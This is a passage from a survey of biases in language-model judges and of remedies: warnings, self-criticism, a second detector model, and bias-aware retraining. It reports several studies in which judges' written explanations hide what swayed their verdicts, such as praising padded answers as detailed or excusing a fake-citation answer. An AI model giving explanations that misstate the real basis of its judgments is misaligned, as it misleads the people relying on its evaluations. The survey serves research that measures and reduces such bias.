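The rise from 6 to 7 may be deserved, since the judge marked the original down for ending with a stray comma. Only the rise from 7 to 8 could come from seeing the history, and at a temperature of 0.7 it could easily be chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of whether an explanation is faithful.

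The averages don't show a consistent preference for revised answers either. Four of the six judges gave average scores 0.09 to 0.17 points higher when they saw the history. The other two gave lower scores, including GPT-4o, whose average fell from 7.44 to 7.20. The example came from GPT-4o, so it goes against that judge's usual behavior.

In another of CALM's examples, GPT-4-Turbo compared two descriptions of the taste of fresh bread and chose A. After seeing a note that 70% of people preferred B, it chose B and referred to "general consensus", which looks like an admission that the note influenced its choice.

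But in its explanation in the clean trial, the judge praises A for describing the aroma and criticizes B for a disclaimer about being unable to taste. In the printed answers, B describes the aroma and A has the disclaimer. Either the judge confused the names or the paper printed the answers in the wrong order. The judge seems to have liked the same text both times, so the note may not have changed its preference. CALM counts the case as a successful manipulation, and readers can spot the problem only from the explanation.

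### Measuring changes in the explanation itself

A judge that changes its verdict has to change its explanation too, so a new explanation alone doesn't show that a cue affected the reasoning. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) therefore measure changes in the explanation only where the verdict stayed the same.

The researchers asked five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to compare two summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw the summaries first without labels, then with one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of traditional software. In further trials, the researchers swapped the labels or replaced them with official-looking badges that carried no information.

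Mistral-7B's verdicts on 1,000 pairs of summaries illustrate the measures. Without labels, it chose summary 1 in 550 pairs and summary 2 in 450. When summary 1 was labelled as the language model's work, it chose summary 1 every time.

- The effect on the verdict is the shift towards the favored summary, from 55% to 100%, or 45 points. The researchers also report what share of all movement went in that direction, which here is 100%.
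- The effect on the explanation comes from the 550 pairs in which Mistral chose summary 1 both times. The researchers turn each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how far the explanation moved after the labels appeared. They also check whether it is closer to a description of the favored label or of the other one.

Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs whether the researchers used the original labels, swapped them, or used the meaningless badges. Any label was enough to produce this choice, so Mistral wasn't following the language-model label. Tapwal and colleagues describe the result with swapped labels as negligible anchoring in one place and strong anchoring in another.

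Mistral changed its verdict in 76% of pairs when it was shown the swapped labels and then told the original ones. The correction itself probably caused most of these changes, because Mistral had chosen summary 1 when shown either set of labels alone.

The scores for the explanations are harder to trust. Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. Two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on this scale, so these figures would mean the explanations were nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when both discuss the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines.

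Mistral's explanations matched the favored label in about 43% of cases, the highest rate of the five judges. That isn't clearly above chance, because an explanation unrelated to either label still has to be closer to one of them.

### Padding, confidence and three ways to prompt

The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident, and compared three prompting schemes. The Baseline prompt requires a verdict and a brief explanation. Structured Chain-of-Thought instructs the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Proof-Before-Preference requires the judge to write notes on those four criteria, with quotations, before it states any preference. The judge must then score the summaries using only those notes, which it may not change.

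In the table, an explanation matches the planted feature if its wording fits that feature, for example by praising a padded summary for its detail or a confident one for its precision. The ranges cover the five judges.

| Scheme | Shift towards padded summary, points | Explanations matching padding | Shift towards confident summary, points | Explanations matching confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
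| Baseline | 4–11 | 30–55% | 4–11 | 48–67% |
| Structured Chain-of-Thought | 9–14 | 48–70% | 8–14 | 50–70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0–2 | 15–26% | 0–2 | 18–26% |

When a judge praises padding as detail, its explanation mentions the planted feature but describes it as a strength. In the repetitive-list test, for example, GPT-3.5 called the padded answer more comprehensive. A reader would have to compare the summaries to notice that the extra detail adds nothing.

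Structured Chain-of-Thought did worst. The researchers suggest that criteria such as fluency lead the judge to reward a confident tone. The printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation and doesn't require any notes or scores, so this scheme may test the effect of naming criteria more than of reasoning about them. It did only a few points worse than the Baseline, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

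Proof-Before-Preference did best, largely because it produced many ties. Its judges called a tie in 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs, while the Baseline judges never did. Ties were the right answer, since two people checked 100 pairs and each called more than 90 of them ties. But a judge that nearly always calls a tie is also hard to sway. The researchers ran a test on pairs with a clear winner but don't say which scheme they used, so it's unclear how well Proof-Before-Preference picks the better summary in such pairs.

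The scheme does make the explanation easier to check. The notes have to quote the document or the summaries, and the verdict has to refer back to the notes, so a reader can confirm that a quotation is real and supports the point. The notes could still be selective, because the printed prompt shows the judge the labels while it writes the notes.

### Reading explanations and reading code

A program judge's code is more closely connected to its verdicts than an LLM judge's explanation is. Deleting a bonus for bullet points from the code can change which answers win, but deleting a sentence from an LLM judge's finished explanation doesn't change its verdict.

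Reading a judge's code isn't always enough to find what swayed it either. PAJAMA's 2025 rubric, for example, didn't explain why answers with fake citations almost never won. But the cause must be somewhere in the program or any small models it uses, and an engineer can change one part at a time to find it.

An LLM judge's explanations are more useful for suggesting tests than for replacing them. Qwen3-235B often mentions ethnicity in its explanations, which would be a good reason to swap or remove that label and see whether the verdicts change. Claude 3 Haiku's explanations would give no reason to test the date label, even though it moved the model's choices by 71 points.

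## Warnings, self-criticism, outside detectors and retraining

A judge's explanations rarely reveal what swayed it, so reading them won't remove its biases. Developers have tried more direct remedies: warning the judge about a bias before it decides, making it criticize its own verdict, having a second model check the verdict, and retraining the judge on answers with planted biases.

Researchers test a remedy by having a judge grade the same biased pairs of answers with and without the remedy. Most of these tests add the biasing feature, such as citations or neat formatting, only to the wrong answer, so a remedy can raise the judge's score just by training it to reject answers with that feature. This would make the judge worse in ordinary use, where many good answers have both citations and neat formatting.

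### A second model that checks the verdict

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to spot verdicts biased by length, answer order, majority opinion or emotional tone. For each bias, they gave judges 500 questions, each in a clean and a biased version. They called a verdict biased if the judge chose correctly in the clean version and wrongly in the biased one.

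A teacher model then explained whether each verdict was biased, and the researchers kept only the explanations that reached the right conclusion. They trained detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the 1,670 that remained. In use, the detector and the judge take turns:

1. The judge chooses an answer.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers and the choice, writes out its reasoning, and ends with "Yes" (biased) or "No".
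3. After a "No", the verdict stands.
4. After a "Yes", the judge reads the detector's reasoning and chooses again. The detector then checks the new verdict, until it finds no bias or reaches a set limit.

The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, when eight judges from 2024 used the 8-billion-parameter detector. Consistency here is the share of questions a judge gets right in both versions.

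| Planted bias | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency | GPT-4o's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 37.2 | 26.2 | 71.6%, 91.2% |
| Majority opinion | 9.9 | 4.1 | 51.8%, 58.8% |
| Emotional tone | 8.5 | 5.9 | 82.4%, 85.2% |
| Answer order | – | 7.2 | – |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5 points is the average of the three accuracy figures, and two-thirds of it comes from an unusual length test. In the clean version, the correct answer to a math problem includes a worked solution. In the biased version, the researchers cut the correct answer to the final number and left the wrong answer's working in place. A judge could then fail because the correct answer has no working to check, rather than because of a bias toward long answers.

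The results suggest that the detector partly made up for this loss by doing the math itself. With its help, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 92% of the biased pairs. Llama's consistency was only 44%, so it was right in at most 52% of the clean pairs. Removing a bias should only return a judge to its clean accuracy, but Llama scored at least 40 points higher than that. GPT-4o's results also suggest that the detector did some of the math, since GPT-4o's accuracy rose to only 76.4% when it saw the detector's "Yes" or "No" without the reasoning.

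Yang and colleagues checked for one kind of overcorrection. They trained another detector on labels without explanations, and it did well on the original test. But its accuracy fell to zero on pairs in which the longer answer was always right, apparently because it had learned to treat choosing the longer answer as a sign of bias. The detector trained on explanations remained accurate on these pairs, and on others in which the majority was always right.

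The gains were smaller on JudgeBench and LLMBar, two benchmarks for judges built by other researchers. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy there by only 1.0 to 2.1 points, and the 14-billion version raised it by 4.6 to 11.1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among the judges that most often kept a biased verdict after the detector answered "Yes".

### The same biases with a warning or a second look

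Newer judges may be able to detect their own bias without a separate detector. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Youbing Yin, Jingyu Wu and colleagues at the bank Capital One compared four conditions: a standard prompt, a prompt that described the bias in advance, feedback from the 8-billion-parameter detector, and self-criticism. In self-criticism, the judge reviews its first choice for signs of the bias, then reads its own analysis and chooses again.

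The researchers reused the detector's four bias tests and built three more, with 500 questions each. The fake authority and confidence tests use questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and the formatting test uses math problems. Llama-3.3-70B added invented citations, a tone of certainty or textbook layout to the wrong answers. It also made the correct answers casual or hedged, or removed their formatting.

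The table shows percent accuracy, except for answer order, where it shows how often the verdict survived a swap.

| Judge | Remedy | Length | Order | Majority | Tone | Authority | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 94.0 | 87.4 | 95.4 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| | Warning | 95.2 | 85.6 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| | Self-criticism | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
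| | Detector | 97.8 | 82.0 | 96.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 95.0 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| | Warning | 94.4 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| | Self-criticism | 95.8 | 78.2 | 92.8 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| | Detector | 97.2 | 76.2 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | None | 76.4 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 51.0 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
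| | Warning | 75.4 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 81.2 | 74.8 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| | Self-criticism | 91.6 | 87.8 | 96.2 | 82.5 | 65.6 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| | Detector | 89.4 | 60.4 | 92.6 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 91.6 | 88.6 |

Self-criticism raised the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Warnings raised it in 13 and lowered it in seven, including all three judges' scores on formatting. But many of these changes are too small to matter. The paper reports Claude's score on answer order with self-criticism as both 91.8% and 92.6%, so a difference of less than a point could easily be chance.

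Warnings made a large difference only for fake authority, where they added 11.6 to 23.8 points. For length, majority opinion and tone, they changed scores by −1.0 to +5.6 points. This roughly agrees with Yang and colleagues, who found that a warning changed Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the same three tests by less than two points.

The three new tests have no clean trials, so a wrong answer could come from bias or ignorance. Gemma's 51.0% on fake authority is about what a judge that didn't know the answers would score by guessing. But its score rose to 74.8% after a warning, which shows that it could answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong.

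### Why self-criticism missed most of the fake citations

Without a remedy, Claude got 106 of the 500 authority questions wrong. Self-criticism corrected 28 of these errors and caused no new ones. The warning corrected 62 and, judging from the totals, caused about three new ones.

In the typical failure, Claude recognized in its critique that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still found no bias. The critic has to decide whether bias influenced the verdict, not whether the verdict is right. It has little evidence for this, because the judge's prompt forbids any explanation and the critic sees only which answer the judge chose. It is also instructed to answer "No" in ambiguous cases. A warning doesn't require anyone to work out why the judge chose an answer, because the judge learns what to disregard before reaching a verdict.

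The question in the paper's example is what link "was confirmed by Wakefield's paper on autism in the Lancet". The correct answer denies any link between the MMR vaccine and autism but adds "not totally sure though". The other says that Wakefield documented a link in a 1998 Lancet paper. In its critique, Claude noted that the research was fraudulent and that the journal had retracted it, but excused the choice of the second answer on the grounds that it responds more directly to the question.

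This is a strange test of fake citations, since the paper exists and the question asks about it. The correct answer is also hedged. The authority test's scores therefore reflect both trust in citations and distrust of hedging, with no way to separate them.

The warning also had the advantage of describing both edits. It told the judge that citations don't make an answer more correct, and not to penalize an answer "for lacking citations or sounding unsure". The paper says the critic received a definition of the bias, but doesn't include the definition's text. A fairer comparison would give the critic the same description as the warned judge.

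### Feedback about an unfamiliar bias

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* concludes that the detector doesn't transfer reliably to biases it wasn't trained on. In tests on three such biases, its feedback lowered accuracy in five of nine cases, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Accuracy fell on formatting for all three judges and on confidence for two. The feedback improved every judge's score on the third bias, fake authority.

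It also made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though its training covered answer order. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. Biases missing from the training therefore can't be the only problem.

False alarms are a likely cause. Gemma got 456 of the 500 formatting questions right without help, so the detector had only 44 mistakes to catch and 456 correct verdicts it could wrongly flag. If false alarms reversed 5% of the correct verdicts, about 23 would become wrong, and the detector would have to fix more than half of the mistakes to keep accuracy from falling. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, half of the verdicts were biased, and even the best detector misclassified about one in six verdicts. A false alarm can also explain the inconsistency when the answer order changes, because reversing the verdict in only one of the two orders makes the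 pair inconsistent.

Developers often don't know which bias to look for, so the Capital One researchers also tested Claude's self-criticism without telling it which one to look for. One version asked about "any systematic bias", and the other defined all seven biases.

| Bias | No remedy | Critic told the bias | Critic given all seven | Critic told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
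| Order | 87.4 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Majority | 95.4 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Tone | 86.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Authority | 78.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 80.8 |

They describe general self-criticism as nearly as effective as the specific kind. That holds for order and tone, but the general version kept only 0.8 points of the specific version's 4.6-point gain for length, and 2.0 of its 5.6-point gain for authority. Listing seven biases kept most of the gain in both cases, but this doesn't test unknown biases because the planted bias was always on the list.

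### Warnings that turn real differences into ties

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* directly tests whether warnings make a judge miss real differences in quality. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and they could call a tie. Without a warning, all three favored answers with citations. When two answers differed only in their source labels and similar displays, GPT-5.5 chose the cited one in 86% of trials. Extra length didn't explain the effect, and naming a source had a larger effect than including its text.

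The central test has 100 pairs in which both answers reach the same correct conclusion. The plain answer gives the full chain of evidence, while the cited answer leaves out or weakens a step. Two people separately preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. The researchers then tried five prompts of increasing strictness, from one with no warning to one that requires ties.

Under the fourth prompt, which puts correctness first, Claude chose the better answer in 71.5% of trials and DeepSeek in 79.0%. Nearly all the rest were ties. Under the strictest prompt, Claude and DeepSeek chose the better answer in 11% to 15% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 2%. The judges no longer favored the answer with citations, but they had also mostly stopped distinguishing a complete argument from an incomplete one.

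A simple instruction to ignore citations did much less harm. In a second set of 50 pairs about company finances, the judges chose the better answer in 88% to 98% of trials under the first three prompts, two of which contain warnings. DeepSeek's rate fell to 46% under a prompt that put correctness first, but both answers were correct, so a tie was arguably the right verdict under that prompt.

The Capital One warning about authority has similar wording. It makes factual correctness the main goal and tells the judge to ignore style, tone and references. That suits TruthfulQA, where one answer is false, but it could make the judge miss real differences between two essays or two research summaries.

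Strict warnings did little harm to accuracy when one answer was plainly wrong. Accuracy stayed at 93% or above when the wrong answer had the citation. The warned judges also mostly chose correctly when the right answer had it, so they weren't simply rejecting every answer with a citation.

Another method removes the citations instead of warning the judge about them. In a first call, a model turns each answer into a plain record of its conclusion, its supporting steps and any gaps. In a second call, the judge compares the records. With this method, all three judges chose the better answer in at least 97% of trials. Part of this result comes from the first call, which does some of the judging by noting missing support.

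### Remedies that don't name a bias

Other remedies try to make the judge more careful in general. In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik tested a plain baseline prompt and eight remedies on five judges. Some remedies add a scoring rubric, a reference answer or step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. Others judge the answers in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts disagree, or take a vote over repeated runs or different models. There are also combinations of these methods. The "combined" remedy in the table uses the rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both orders.

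The table shows percent agreement with human preferences on 400 MT-Bench pairs, and with the known better answer on about 200 LLMBar pairs. Each LLMBar pair contains a good answer and an attractive but worse one.

| Judge | MT-Bench: none | Both orders | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: none | Both orders | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
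| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice, since it never lowered a judge's score on MT-Bench or LLMBar. The combined remedy gave the largest gains on MT-Bench, and the gains for Claude and Flash remain statistically significant after correcting for the 20 combinations tested. On LLMBar, however, it lowered Llama's score by 13 points.

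Judging each pair in both orders helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, largely because it produces more ties. People called a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, but most of the LLM judges did so in only 3% or 4%, so more ties can raise their agreement with people. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so each tie counts as a mistake.

Higher agreement didn't mean less bias. Soumik measured bias separately, on pairs of answers that should tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature minus the share against it. Four of the judges strongly preferred an answer in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold text, to the same content in plain prose. Their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. The revised study averages these scores over both orders of the answers, which removes the position problem in the original formatting test.

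Step-by-step reasoning cut Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. With the combined remedy the preference was 0.73, even though that remedy raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points. GPT-4o had no clear length preference without a remedy (−0.04), but it favored longer answers with step-by-step reasoning (0.26) and with the combined remedy (0.28). The length test used 50 pairs, so its scores are rough, but no remedy reduced length bias in all the judges.

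Part of the judges' preference for markdown may reflect real usefulness. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges' preference was strongest for math and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. A judge told to ignore formatting altogether would choose markdown less often than the two people did.

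Soumik also reports negligible position bias, at 0.04 or less, but measured it on pairs of identical answers, for which a judge can easily call a tie. On real pairs from MT-Bench, requiring both orders to agree raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 points, depending on the judge. Roughly that share of verdicts must have changed with the order, even though the judges had little overall preference for the first answer.

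### Retraining the judge

Zhou and colleagues also retrained judges to resist the twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench. They started from ordinary pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For biases inside an answer, GPT-4o wrote extra bad answers that contained subtle errors and emphasized the planted feature. GPT-4o then checked whether the preferred answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new examples.

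For a judge that writes its verdicts, training has two stages. The model first imitates a small set of GPT-4o's explanations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it judges the same pair four times, earning a point for each correct verdict and losing half a point for each badly formatted one. Training then makes the outputs that score above the average of the four more likely. Most of the drop in the bias sensitivity rate comes from the second stage, since imitation alone lowered the rate only from 26.9% to 26.4%.

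A reward model learns by contrast. Let s⁺ be its score for the preferred answer, s⁻ its score for the ordinary rejected answer, and s̃ᵢ its scores for the bad answers with planted features. Training minimizes

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ]

with τ set to 0.5. Suppose that the scores are 2 for the preferred answer, 0 for the ordinary bad one and 1.5 for one with a fake citation. The fraction is 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. If the score of the cited answer falls to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss drops to 0.07. The model therefore gains most by lowering its score for whichever bad answer comes closest to winning.

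The table compares this method with ordinary preference training. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are general tests of judging ability.

| Judge | Training | Sensitivity | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, biased | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 45.8 |
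| | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| | Bias-aware | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| | Bias-aware | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 72.1 | 67.3 |
| | Bias-aware | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

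With bias-aware training, the judge that writes its verdicts was about half as sensitive to the planted biases as it was with ordinary training, and the reward models were about a third as sensitive. Zhou and colleagues say that general ability didn't suffer, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with ordinary training, the written judge lost 0.7 to 3.7 points on each of the four general tests. The reward models improved slightly on three of the tests but lost 2.6 and 4.0 points on JudgeBench.

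That loss may be avoidable. When the researchers trained the Qwen reward model on the same biased examples with a simpler training objective, which compares two answers at a time, it scored 63.1% on JudgeBench and its sensitivity was 14.4%. Most of the resistance evidently comes from the biased examples. Adding more of them when training the written judge did not make it more resistant. With equal amounts of biased and ordinary data, its sensitivity was 11.9%, and its agreement on RMB fell to 53.2%.

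Training and testing used the same twelve biases, so these scores don't show resistance to unseen ones. The retrained reward models are 5.0 and 6.5 points more accurate on biased pairs than on clean ones, the same sign of overcorrection that the written judge showed.

### Teaching a judge to ignore a cue, not oppose it

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how such overcorrection arises. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, they trained small models on questions with two options and a false claim about majority opinion, such as "90% of people choose X". If the claim always supports the wrong option, a model can get every answer right by choosing the other one without reading the question. If the claim supports the right option half the time, following or opposing it is no better than guessing, so the model has to work out the answer.

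The researchers tried both kinds of training on Qwen3-4B. The model earned a reward for correct answers, with a bonus for resisting a wrong claim and a penalty for following one. It got no bonus for agreeing with a correct claim. The table shows how often its answer stayed the same after the claim appeared.

| Training | Majority supports the wrong option | Majority supports the right option |
|---|---|---|
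| None | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Claims always wrong | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Claims right half the time | 80.0% | 89.7% |

Judges trained only on wrong claims scored best on the usual kind of bias test, and the harm from this training appeared only when the majority was right. Zhou and colleagues added features such as citations and headings only to bad answers, so their training also rewarded judges for opposing the cue. A balanced version would add those features to good answers equally often.

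Wang and colleagues also tested biases that the training hadn't covered. On two other sets of questions, accuracy against a false appeal to authority rose from 41.5% to 50.5% and from 26.5% to 43.0%. The paper's largest reported transfer, a 39-point gain against irrelevant distractions, is less certain because the untrained model's accuracies on that test are identical for two different sets of questions, which suggests a copying mistake.

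Learning to discount claims about what others think didn't help the model resist bias from answer order. When the correct option came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

Imitation again did worse than reinforcement learning. The researchers trained other copies of the model to imitate examples of good reasoning. In 50 sampled responses, these copies used phrases about thinking independently 89% of the time but brought in relevant knowledge only 12% of the time. One wrote that it wouldn't let authority influence it, but then used no physics and chose the option the authority had recommended.

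### What the remedies cost

A warning adds a paragraph to the prompt but requires no extra calls. Self-criticism takes two more calls for each verdict, one for the critique and one for the new decision. Both work with closed models, which developers can't retrain.

The detector needs its own graphics card. Yang and colleagues measured an extra 1.5 seconds and about $2.40 per 1,000 verdicts with GPT-4o as the judge. Removing citations before judging costs more. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports a cost of about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5, more than five times the price of a single call.

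Judging in both orders doubles the number of calls, but switching to a cheaper model can save more than the extra calls cost. In Soumik's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined remedy cost about $1 per 1,000 verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4 about $15, and their agreement with people was nearly the same.

Retraining takes a lot of computing at the start but requires no additional calls later. Zhou and colleagues used eight A100 graphics cards to retrain models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A developer who later discovers a new bias would have to make new examples and train again, whereas a new warning takes a few minutes to write.
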